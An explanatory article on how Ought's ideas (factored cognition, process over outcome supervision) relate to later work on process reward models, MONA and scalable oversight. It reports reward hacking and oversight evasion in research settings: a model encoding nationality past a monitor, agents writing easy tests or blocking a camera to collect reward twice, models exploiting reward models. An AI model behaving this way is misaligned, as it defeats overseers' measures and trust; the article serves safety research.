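# Ought's influence on process supervision and scalable oversight research

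## What Ought proposed and where its ideas came from

Ought was a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco that looked for ways to use machine learning on questions whose answers are hard to check. Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, came from Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab. In a talk on Ought's work, he gave the examples of whether to have a particular medical procedure and what risks come with deploying an AI system. In May 2018 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave the new organization $525,000, and two more grants by 2020 brought the total to about $3.1 million. Open Philanthropy's staff explained the 2018 grant in *Ought — General Support (2018)*, writing that they trusted the judgement of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and technical advisor to the funder, who was excited by the plan and was making his own grant.

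By 2022 Ought called itself an applied machine learning lab, and Stuhlmüller and his colleague Jungwon Byun were building Elicit, an AI research assistant that started with literature reviews. Elicit later left the nonprofit and became a public benefit corporation, with $9 million in venture funding according to a MapQuest listing generated from Ought's website.

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. In 2018, Ought's researchers explored whether hard thinking could be split into pieces small enough for a person with little time to handle. In 2022, they urged developers to train AI on how it reasons rather than on how its results score. Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have since done work that looks quite similar. It is harder to say whether they did it because of Ought, since Christiano had proposed much of the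 underlying scheme before Ought wrote about it.

### Factored cognition

Ought published its background study of the idea in March 2018. By July, it had released two prototype programs for trying the idea out, Mosaic and Patchwork, according to a progress update (Ought, 2018).

Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes and a computer. She can look up facts, calculate and weigh a few considerations, but she can't answer a question from a branch of physics that is new to her. She could do much more if she could hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. Each copy is as able and willing as she is and has its own 15 minutes, but runs so fast that its answer comes back at once. If every copy can also use 100 copies, there are 10,000 at the next level, and so on down. The question is what such a tree of people could and could not work out.

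Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard thinking splits into small, mostly independent tasks, each doable without seeing the whole. This is a much stronger claim than saying it is useful to decompose a task, which means splitting it into subtasks and combining their results. Any office does that, but its workers share years of context and can ask each other questions.

Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* recasts the hypothesis as a problem in algorithm design. Let H be a helpful person with 15 minutes, treated as a function that takes in text, returns text, and remembers nothing between calls. Let f(x, n) be a program that takes a task x and may call H at most n times. Ideally, one simple f would exist such that, for every task x and every rival method g, some number of calls n makes f(x, n) at least as good a solution as g's. Ought's researchers admitted that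 this question is not precise, because judging which of two solutions is better is a hard cognitive task, and because f or g might have some answers built in. They therefore asked informally whether enough short and mostly context-free tasks, put together in the right way, can solve any cognitive problem to any standard.

They thought it reasonable to expect that the answer is no. A yes would mean that no task requires the years of study people now devote to it. They kept the question anyway because pursuing it might produce systems that scale well in practice before they hit a limit.

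The scheme works for arithmetic. In an example from Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, H has to multiply 351 by 5019. She asks one helper for 300 × 5019 and another for 50 × 5019, gets 1,505,700 and 250,950, and has a third add these to 5019, which gives 1,761,669. A mathematics textbook is a much harder case, because a student who reaches a problem halfway through the book has built up concepts by solving many simpler ones. In a May 2018 talk, which Ought later published as a transcript, Stuhlmüller said it was not entirely clear to him how a crowd of people with 15 minutes each could replace that preparation.

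### Christiano's amplification scheme

Running these trees with people was a temporary way to produce training data, and the plan for using the data was Christiano's. In iterated amplification, as Ought described it, the process starts with a fast but untrained model, A. In the amplification step, a person works on a question for a single short step and may send subquestions to A. The two together are slow, but they can answer more than the person could alone. In the distillation step, A is trained to reproduce quickly what the slow pair does. The person then gets the improved A, and the process repeats. If each round doubles the size of the tree, then after n rounds A approximates a tree with roughly 2ⁿ members, without anyone having to run the full tree.

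Ought's researchers took this approach because they thought two more direct methods would not scale. If developers train a model on tasks paired with human solutions, they have no data better than what people can write. If they reward the model for solutions that look good, they get solutions that look good but may not be good. Four years later, this second objection was one of the two main arguments for supervising process.

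Ought's researchers described the taxonomy as "mostly a review of Paul Christiano's work on amplification", and Christiano sat on Ought's board. They added to his work by isolating the assumption that amplification depends on and studying it separately. No model in 2018 could fill the role of A, so they planned to run amplification with people in place of the AI, according to a project summary published by the Future of Life Institute.

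A related idea of Christiano's also lies behind the May 2018 talk. In it, Stuhlmüller contrasted "external supervision", which rewards a system for success at a task, with "internal supervision", which also covers the system's thinking, and described a spectrum between them. The internal end was attractive because any bad result would have to come through a sequence of steps that people had endorsed. This is close to what Christiano called approval-directed agents, which choose each action because an overseer would approve of it, not because it best achieves some goal.

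Stuhlmüller later wrote that the talk had mixed approval-directed agents with two other ideas, distillation and transparency. The distinction matters because distillation trains a network to reproduce the tree's answers, but not necessarily the reasoning steps that led to them. One reader found the plan circular because it breaks the work into small steps, discards them, and then trains a model on high-level questions and answers, which is the training it was supposed to avoid as unsafe. Stuhlmüller's remarks on transparency partly address this objection, since he wanted developers to look inside the distilled network and verify that it does what the tree did. But the scheme then depends on interpretability tools as well as decomposition.

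### The 2022 argument for process

Stuhlmüller and Byun gave the spectrum new names in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which they posted in April 2022. At one end they put outcome-based systems, where training tunes every part to improve a score for the final result. Their example is MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. One of its networks represents the position, a second predicts how the position will change, and a third estimates the value of a position and proposes moves. Training adjusts all three together to win more reward, so the apparent "world model" need not represent the world in a way a person would recognize.

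Process-based systems are at the other end. In these systems, people understand how the task breaks down and supervise the reasoning steps directly. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them, even though they had no record of very similar telescopes to go on.

Ought's main illustration is a literature review by someone who wants to know whether iron supplements will help or hurt her. She first specifies what kind of iron and which benefits she means, and how she will decide. She then searches for candidate papers and checks whether each study addresses her question in people like her, is a randomized controlled trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and has a low enough risk of bias. She discards every study that fails any of these checks and writes a summary answer that explains the evidence in the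 rest. If no studies remain, she relaxes the question and searches again. Ought calls this far from a great process, but a person can teach a model to recognize a randomized trial, and correct its mistakes, without knowing whether iron supplements help.

In a process-based system, as the post uses the term, the subtasks are meaningful independently of one another, each component learns its own job from human demonstrations or feedback on that job, and no overall score is used to retune the components. For example, a process-based question-answering system would have separately trained networks for writing search queries, extracting relevant passages and summarizing them. Stuhlmüller and Byun placed WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, in the middle of the spectrum because it learned its search strategies from ratings of the final answers. They regarded breaking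 long tasks into short, independently meaningful ones as the fundamental problem, whether the designer does it or the system does it as it runs, and they identified this problem with factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* primer, a programming tutorial from September 2022, makes the same connection.

Later researchers mostly use looser definitions. They use "process supervision" to mean feedback on the individual steps a system takes to reach a result, and "outcome supervision" to mean feedback on the final result only. The steps are usually those of a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. The feedback often comes from a reward model, a model trained to score another model's outputs so that developers can select among them or train on the scores. An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained on labels for outcomes, and a process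 reward model (PRM) is trained on a label for each step. Developers can apply these methods to a single large network without dividing it into parts that anyone understands, so a system can have process supervision in this later sense and still fall well short of what Ought asked for.

The difference also matters for faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. In Ought's 2018 design, each worker saw only the text that others passed along, so no hidden state could build up from one step to the next. A single network that writes out its reasoning might still carry hidden state between steps.

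Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons for preferring process. One is that some tasks, such as forecasting over decades, AI policy and alignment research itself, have no measurable outcome, or none that arrives in time. Outcome data is plentiful for other tasks, such as keeping people watching videos, persuading them in short conversations, or designing new toxic molecules, so AI that learns only from outcomes will get good at these much faster. A developer who could reliably break a thirty-year question into short ones would not have to wait thirty years for the training signal.

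Their other reason is that AI systems may game the measures they are trained on. Nobody knows how to specify an objective such as "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so developers train on proxies, which cannot fully separate what seems good from what is good. As systems grow more capable, more effort goes into raising the measured score, and if compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easier way to raise it, systems will eventually do that. The heading of this part, "safety by construction", is bolder than its text. They claim only that systems in which every component was built to fill an understood role *may* avoid this failure, and that limits on black-box computation would lower the risk of a model hiding extensive knowledge from its overseers.

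"There are almost no new ideas here," they wrote, and they credited any new ones "primarily" to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. Uesato, a DeepMind researcher who published experiments on process and outcome feedback later that year, had discussed the subject with them and commented on a draft.

### Objections

Stuhlmüller and Byun raised the most obvious difficulty themselves, which is that end-to-end training tends to perform better. If developers start with a sensible decomposition and adjust the parts to improve the overall result, the score will almost always go up, but the parts will stop meaning anything in isolation. Computer vision and language processing had both moved toward end-to-end training in this way. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that an advanced process-based system could prevent this, because one of its components would review proposed changes and reject any that improved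 the score but blurred what each part is for.

A commenter on *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* asked why the operators of such a system would keep that rule under pressure to optimize. The commenter thought modular systems might win out instead because they cost less. For example, a robot arm manufacturer could combine a general-purpose vision network with a general-purpose action network rather than train a new one. Someone replied that a system tuned only for results may also misbehave in unfamiliar conditions, and that its operators have selfish reasons to worry about this.

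The self-defence argument is weak, and the authors partly conceded this when they noted that it covers only individual systems and needs a fairly sharp distinction between parts with a clear role and parts without one. Their fallback argument is better. They argued that process supervision need not win everywhere. If early advanced AI causes trouble, people will want to switch to it for the highest-stakes uses, and they can only do so if somebody has worked out how. That is a reason to do the research even if outcome-based training dominates in the meantime.

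Another reader doubted that process-based systems are easier to make safe at all. An engineer who knows what outcome a model was optimized for, and in what environment, may predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of hand-written code. It is probably also easier to automatically generate inputs that break the model, and so to guard against them. On this view, limited human supervision might do more good if people used it to specify the outcome better. This objection is strong where a good specification is within reach, but much weaker against the argument from missing outcomes, since nobody can now measure what a vaccine policy will have done in thirty years.

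The most detailed criticism came from the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes in 2023, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. An AI working out how to make cheaper lidar sensors for cars might think, print a proposed step, then think again and print another. Although the printouts look like a process, each is the *outcome* of thinking that nobody can see, and Byrnes objected that calling this process-based is "almost a shell game".

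The version he criticized, however, was one he had learned from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. In this version, the AI may think for hours in ways no one can follow, as long as it is cut off from the outside world while it does so. Human auditors then judge some of its proposed steps before anyone carries them out, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to the step in question. Since the training signal never depends on what happens in the world afterwards, it cannot reward the AI for quietly grabbing power along the way. Karnofsky replied in a comment that he only hoped an AI might not develop unintended behavior if training never specifically reinforced it, and that he was not claiming to rule out dangerous planning.

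Byrnes accepted that the method solves this narrow problem, but he expected it to make the AI far less capable. For example, an AI designing an airplane might propose emailing a supplier to ask at what temperature it tempers its steel bolts. The auditor would need to understand much of the design to tell that this email is the useful one among a thousand similar ones, and might end up redoing the project.

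Byrnes said he was not discussing Ought's version, which he took to centre on limiting how much black-box thinking happens in each step, but one of his asides still applies to it. If each step contains only a little hidden computation, he wrote, he stops worrying about a sudden betrayal and starts to doubt that the AI can get much useful work done. Someone who believes the factored cognition hypothesis can reply that small steps are enough for hard problems, but someone who doubts it has no reason to think that an AI made safe in Ought's way could do much useful work. The 2022 argument therefore depends heavily on whether small steps are enough, which Ought had asked in 2018 and which its own researchers half expected to be false.

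### What counts as evidence of influence

The strongest evidence that Ought shaped later research is explicit credit or citation by the people who did it. For example, the AI safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA attributes its definition of factored cognition to "Ought, 2018". But a citation shows only that researchers knew the work, not whether they would have done anything differently without it. Karnofsky cited Stuhlmüller and Byun's post when he wrote about process-based supervision in 2022, yet Byrnes reports that he got the idea mainly from Christiano. In a case like that, most of the credit belongs to Christiano, and Ought gets some for writing a version that people could cite.

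Ought had plenty of personal contact with other researchers, but this is weaker evidence of influence. Stuhlmüller presented factored cognition at a joint seminar of DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in May 2018, and Ought thanked Jan Leike, Jeff Wu and William Saunders, all of whom went on to study oversight at OpenAI, for feedback on its early chapters. Such contact shows that an idea could have spread but not in which direction, and in Uesato's case the authors' own acknowledgment indicates that it spread towards Ought.

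Resemblance alone is the weakest evidence of Ought's influence. Researchers were supervising the intermediate steps of neural networks before Ought existed, and in the May 2018 talk Stuhlmüller pointed to one such system, the Neural Programmer-Interpreter. Two groups that had both read Christiano could also arrive at much the same method without reading each other's work.

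## Process reward models at DeepMind and OpenAI

Seven months after Ought's 2022 post, researchers at DeepMind ran an experiment on the distinction it drew. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tested whether a language model that writes out its reasoning learns better from feedback on its steps or on its answer. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with worked solutions and whole-number answers.

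### The DeepMind comparison

They measured final-answer error, the share of test problems a model gets wrong, and reasoning error, the share of solutions with the right answer that contain at least one wrong step. Anyone with an answer key can throw out solutions with wrong answers, but can't use it to detect bad reasoning that leads to the right answer.

In the main comparison, DeepMind researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on process by having it imitate the worked solutions. To train on outcomes, they showed the same base model five worked examples and had it attempt each training problem 96 times. They then trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer, whatever the reasoning, and repeated the cycle. At test time, each model attempted every question 96 times and gave its most common answer. Their error rates were similar, at 22.3% for the process-trained model and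 23.5% for the outcome-trained one. But among solutions that reached the right answer, raters found faulty steps in 11.4% of the process-trained model's and 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's.

One of those faulty solutions is for a problem about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated that he uses 6 masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", but still got the right total of 12 for two days.

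The reasoning error rates are noisy because they come from only 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. The answer-trained model does worse whether a solution counts as faulty only when both raters object (7.9% against 4.8%) or when at least one does (31.7% against 18.0%).

The researchers also trained reward models. For the PRM, annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake were labeled correct, and that step and all later ones were labeled incorrect. For the ORM, every step was labeled correct if the final answer was right, even if an earlier step was wrong, and incorrect otherwise. The PRM was trained on only 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

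| Training | How the final solution is chosen | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitate worked solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitate worked solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Train on attempts with the right answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Train on attempts with the right answer | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
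| Train on attempts the ORM rates highest | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Surprisingly, the ORM's predictions for individual steps matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the answer-based labels it had trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognizing a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Training against the ORM therefore brought most of the benefit of step feedback without step labels.

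This result complicates a simple contrast between process and outcome, but the researchers warned that it may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers. In other domains, a bad process can raise the score, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied. The researchers concluded, roughly as Ought had, that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success and that process feedback suits the rest.

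Uesato and colleagues cite Stuhlmüller and Byun's post twice. In the introduction, they cite it with a 2020 DeepMind article to support the warning that training on outcomes may produce strategies people find hard to understand. Later they cite it as an earlier use of the process and outcome framing, which they also knew from informal discussion. They write that, to their knowledge, "this is the first empirical paper to discuss" the framing.

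The 2022 paper explicitly credits Ought with a way of framing the problem, while the ORM came from a 2021 OpenAI paper by Karl Cobbe and colleagues. Ought's post also credits Uesato, so influence ran both ways. DeepMind already had part of the safety argument. In 2020, Uesato and several colleagues had published algorithms that remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its feedback, and the 2022 paper calls these a particularly pure version of process-based feedback. The paper cites Christiano's work on amplification directly when it discusses how people could come to understand harder steps.

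### Let's Verify Step by Step

OpenAI's researchers repeated the comparison in May 2023 with a stronger model, far more human feedback and harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 to write solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, one step per line. Human labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers trained the PRM on these labels only up to the first wrong step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. It includes 4,500 problems from MATH's test set, so the researchers tested on the remaining 500.

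The researchers tested the reward models with best-of-N selection. A language model wrote N solutions to each problem, the reward model picked the one it scored highest, and the researchers checked that solution's final answer. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM's pick was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the ORM's pick and 69.6% for the most common answer. The PRM's lead grew as N increased.

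To rank whole solutions, the PRM needs one number for each. Lightman and colleagues used the probability that every step is correct, which they computed as a product:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the PRM's probability that step i is correct. Five steps at 0.98 score 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90, but a single doubtful step at 0.2 among the five cuts the score to 0.98⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.18. A product also penalizes length, since fifty steps at 0.98 score only 0.36. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) compares several ways of combining step scores and finds that the lowest step score tracks correctness best overall. Under that rule, a solution whose steps all score 0.98 would score 0.98 at any length.

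The main comparison between the ORM and the PRM is confounded by differences in their training data. The ORM trained on over ten times as much data, but the PRM's data deliberately included extra instructive mistakes. To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labelers. Models trained on step labels performed better at every data size. Outcome-trained models did worse partly because an answer key marks solutions as correct even when they reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. Using the large PRM to decide which solutions were correct improved outcome training noticeably, but it still performed worse than training on step labels.

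*Let's Verify Step by Step* used the same small-scale set-up to measure the benefit of active learning, which means choosing the most informative examples to label. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions selected for labelling, 80% were the highest-rated ones with wrong answers, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. The other 20% were the highest-rated of the rest. The paper estimated that this made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions at random. Retraining the small PRM along the way made the process unstable and brought no gain.

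The PRM also did best on 234 questions from recent advanced placement exams and mathematics competitions, scoring 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

OpenAI's researchers credit their method to Uesato and colleagues and to Cobbe and colleagues. The main text of *Let's Verify Step by Step* cites Ought once, in section 6.2, for the claim that process supervision is inherently safer because it directly rewards a sound chain of thought instead of relying on outcomes as a proxy. The acknowledgements thank Uesato and his DeepMind co-author Francis Song. OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), lists three references, including the DeepMind paper but not Ought's post. Ought also had personal contact with the OpenAI team through Jan Leike, one of the paper's co-authors. But the experiment could have gone ahead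 unchanged without Ought's post.

The experiment didn't test the one claim attributed to Ought. Lightman and colleagues used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions and never trained the solution-writing model against it. They could therefore show that the PRM picks right answers more reliably, but not that a model trained on its scores would be safer. OpenAI's announcement described the result as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, at least in mathematics. Ought had expected the safer method to perform worse in most cases.

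### How this differs from Ought's proposal

OpenAI kept the direct supervision of steps that Ought had called for, but left out the "human-understandable task decompositions". One network writes the whole solution as a continuous transcript, using the earlier steps as context for each new one. No step could be given to someone as a self-contained task, and no separate component handles it.

Lightman and colleagues also used final answers to filter the solutions that taught the model its format, to select wrong solutions for labelling, and to score the results. With thirty-year forecasts, researchers couldn't select wrong answers or score results this way, because the outcomes wouldn't be known yet. They could still label steps, since finding the first mistake doesn't require a known answer. Lightman and colleagues had this in mind, as they expected more complex domains to lack easily checked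 answers. But they tested process supervision only on problems with known answers, and Ought's argument is about tasks where outcomes are unavailable.

### Training on checkable answers

In a 2022 post, Ought wrote that the history of machine learning was "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning", and that DeepMind and OpenAI were better equipped to train on outcomes than to collect feedback on process. Ought also suggested that impressive results from process feedback might shift researchers' tastes. OpenAI's result was impressive, but the next large advance in reasoning models came from training on final answers.

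The Chinese company DeepSeek described the approach in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A first model, R1-Zero, learned from two fixed rules, one that rewards a correct final answer and one that rewards putting the reasoning between the right tags. For each question the model writes 16 responses, and training compares each response's reward with the group's:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

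Suppose all 16 responses have the right format and four have the right answer. Each correct response then gets an A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes each correct response more likely as a whole, including any bad steps it contains. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

DeepSeek's researchers had tried PRMs and listed them among their unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is right was also hard, because models label steps poorly and human labelling doesn't scale. They wrote that a model in training will learn to exploit the PRM, and that retraining the PRM to keep up takes extra resources. They still found PRMs good at reranking finished responses, which is how OpenAI had used them, and said their own failures didn't prove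 the approach unworkable. In these passages they cite Uesato, Lightman and the developers of a later PRM called Math-Shepherd, but not Ought.

Exploitation is the most important of these complaints for Ought's argument, because Ought had recommended process supervision as a way to avoid gamed measures. A PRM can be gamed too, since a model can learn to write steps that score well without being right. But DeepSeek's researchers avoided both outcome and process reward models for reasoning tasks, so they rejected process supervision as part of rejecting learned graders in general. Their alternative works only where a rule can check the answer, and they acknowledged that reliable checking doesn't extend well to open-ended writing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise attributes R1's success without a PRM to checkable tasks, and concedes that outcome rewards may not be enough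 for subjective ones. Ought's case for process supervision on tasks without outcomes still stands, mostly because nobody in this line of work has tested it.

Much of the later work on PRMs tried to reduce the cost of labels. Math-Shepherd scores a step by how often fresh attempts from that point reach the right answer, so it needs no human labelers. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a model on outcome labels alone and derives step scores from it, and one version used almost 39 times less computation than Math-Shepherd. Both methods score every step, but they derive the scores from final answers, so by Ought's standard they are outcome-based systems with finer-grained feedback.

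The early labels also suit reasoning models poorly. These models often make a mistake and then correct it, so labels that stop at the first error miss much of what they do. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) presents a PRM for this kind of reasoning. It reached 81.6% on 500 MATH problems when choosing among 64 solutions, 3.8 points ahead of the next-best PRM. Another PRM in the comparison, trained on OpenAI's PRM800K, tended to label incorrect steps as correct.

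Step scores also don't always work best for selecting solutions. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) studies language models that fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. On 500 MATH problems, choosing among finished solutions with an ORM beat steering the model with a PRM by 9.85 points. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of a possibly weak PRM from that of the wasteful steering method, which keeps only the top-scoring candidate at each stage. The ORM also had to be trained on similar problems. One trained only on grade-school mathematics reached about 7%, no better than a single unaided attempt.

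### Rewarding steps by foresight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is the later work that comes closest to Ought's safety argument, though it has little to do with PRMs for mathematics. It addresses how to stop an AI from learning a plan whose early steps set up a cheat in the later ones. Its scheme, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), is the one Karnofsky had described and Byrnes had criticized. In January 2025, Byrnes added a note to *Thoughts on process-based supervision* saying that the idea is now also called MONA.

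Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximize the reward for that action plus the discounted rewards for everything that follows. MONA chooses it to maximize only

r(now) + r(approval)

where the approval term is an overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how useful the action will be.

In one experiment, a model first writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are correct, but not on how much they cover. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 for correctness, and the code then earns 1 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training without discounting uses the total reward, which is 2 with easy tests and 1.6 with thorough ones, so it pushes the model towards easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on that step's reward, which is 1 either way, so it gives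 no such push. In the actual experiment, the ordinarily trained model earned more measured reward, but the MONA model wrote better code as judged by separate, high-quality tests.

In another experiment, a model rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then makes a decision based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the correct decision perfectly and cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model still learned to pass the information along, for example by describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

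The first two experiments used small, contrived settings with two steps each. To leave the coding model room to improve, the researchers had to tell it that it was a bad programmer. A third experiment, in a simple grid world, allowed longer plans. The ordinarily trained agent learned to block a camera so it could collect a reward twice, but the MONA agent didn't.

The ordinarily trained language models received the same step-by-step rewards as the MONA models but still cheated. So scoring each step isn't enough if training then adds the scores together, because an early step can still earn credit for the cheating it makes possible later. Ought's rule against using an overall score to retune the components would also block that credit. Cheating also returned when the researchers based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model finished the task, so they rule out automatic step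 labels like Math-Shepherd's.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does nothing about cheating within one step, such as code that simply lists the expected test outputs. They say it would also struggle to find anything like AlphaGo's move 37, a Go move that baffled experts until it proved brilliant, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They don't recommend MONA for current systems. They thereby concede part of Byrnes's objection about capability.

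MONA closely resembles the approach in Ought's earlier post, which sketched a business adviser that imitates decisions a supervisor judges good "in foresight" and contrasted it with one trained on decisions that look good in hindsight. But the MONA paper doesn't cite Ought. It cites Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents as a similar target, so the documented line of work runs from Christiano to DeepMind without including Ought. The paper also cites Uesato's 2020 work on tampering and the DeepMind and OpenAI papers on step-level feedback, and it thanks Uesato for conversations about process supervision.

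## Task decomposition in scalable oversight

Ought's case for process supervision depends on whether hard problems can be solved in small steps, which its researchers tested with human participants between 2018 and 2020. In the same years, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed oversight schemes that rely on much the same assumption.

### Ought's experiments with people

The simplest test was a relay in which 103 programmers took turns at problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematics and code, from September to November 2018. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed both to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans (2020) report in *Solving math problems by relay* that the players spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved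 four.

The longest chain had 41 players and probably failed because of one wrong line of code, which nobody found in a ten-minute turn. One participant later recalled opening ten-page documents that took a whole turn to read. Players got further when someone had left them a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The relay is weak evidence for or against factored cognition because the volunteers were spread thinly over the problems, some could not have solved them alone, and Ought had no comparison group of people working solo.

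In a year-end update, Ought (2018) described a second experiment, which used question trees. It ran seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 people each, drawn from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In most sessions, participants split up reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, and had 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least an hour or two, so they finished only a few. Limiting how much text each person could read and write seemed to work better than limiting their time, which made people frantic. Ought also added "oracles", people with the full text who answered the easy subquestions and left the doubtful ones to everyone else. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

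In March 2019 Ought switched from decomposing the work of answering questions to decomposing the work of judging experts' answers. *What we do and why* (2019) explains that checking a Sudoku is easier than solving one, and that the trees for producing answers had grown too large. A judgment between two answers can also serve as a reward in training. The 2019 piece adds that Ought would like to use systems trained end to end, as long as people could evaluate the outputs. This position is close to outcome supervision and differs from what Stuhlmüller and Byun argued three years later.

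In Ought's 2019 set-up, a judge had to decide which of two experts was describing a music review honestly, but could read only 650 characters. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and for each question a new judge chose between their answers in the same way. One tree of these questions ran for over two months, with 22 people completing 195 assignments, and didn't produce an answer. Ought conceded that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably.

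*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes Ought's next experiment, which used small argument trees. An employee read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and backed the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second person added quotations that undermined the claim. Each judge then saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

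Across 49 reviews, judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of steps, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. However, the researchers chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, and the results depended heavily on that choice. Under another reasonable rule, the method classified 59% of claims correctly, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Two levels were also not clearly better than one, even though some judges at two levels saw more text. This is the more serious problem, because factored cognition depends on deeper trees performing better.

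Some failures came from the loss of context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations described the activists as "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which seems to fit the claim, but according to another part of the review, one of them is a college graduate. The evidence against the claim was scattered over the review, so no short quotation could include it all.

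### What the laboratories built

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (October 2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested iterated amplification on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, a model had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated dozens of times. A program stood in for the human expert and split the task in half, so that shuffling 2k times became shuffling k times twice. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labeled answers. Because a program did the splitting, the researchers warned that their results provided no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. Ought was trying to answer that question, but the paper does not cite its work.

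A month later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out DeepMind's version, recursive reward modeling. A person trains an agent, A₁, using a reward model trained on her feedback. A₁ then helps her judge the work of A₂, A₂ helps her judge A₃, and so on. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, she would have helper agents summarize the plot, check the grammar and track character development. The scheme assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. That assumption was also one of Ought's reasons for changing course four months later.

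Leike and colleagues describe the scheme as an instance of Christiano's iterated amplification. They leave open whether small mistakes by one agent would lead to larger ones in the next. According to *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, it also matters how well people can use transparency tools to prevent deceptive behavior in the agent and the reward model.

Leike and colleagues cite Stuhlmüller and Christiano for a rival approach in which a model imitates an expert's reasoning. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, the model would break the question into smaller ones about the population, how many pineapples a Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples keep. Leike and colleagues thought this approach might be easier to interpret and trust than their own, but possibly too weak to compete with it. They thank both men for detailed feedback.

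OpenAI's researchers first applied these ideas to a large real task in September 2021. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes how they trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. A fixed program cuts a book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens (word fragments) each, and the model summarizes every passage. The program then joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarizes each group. This process repeats until one summary covers the book. For context, the model also receives earlier summaries from the same level.

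The model learned from summaries that people wrote and from their choices between pairs of summaries that it wrote. People compared each summary only with the text the model had been given, so they did not have to read the book. Having them read it would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

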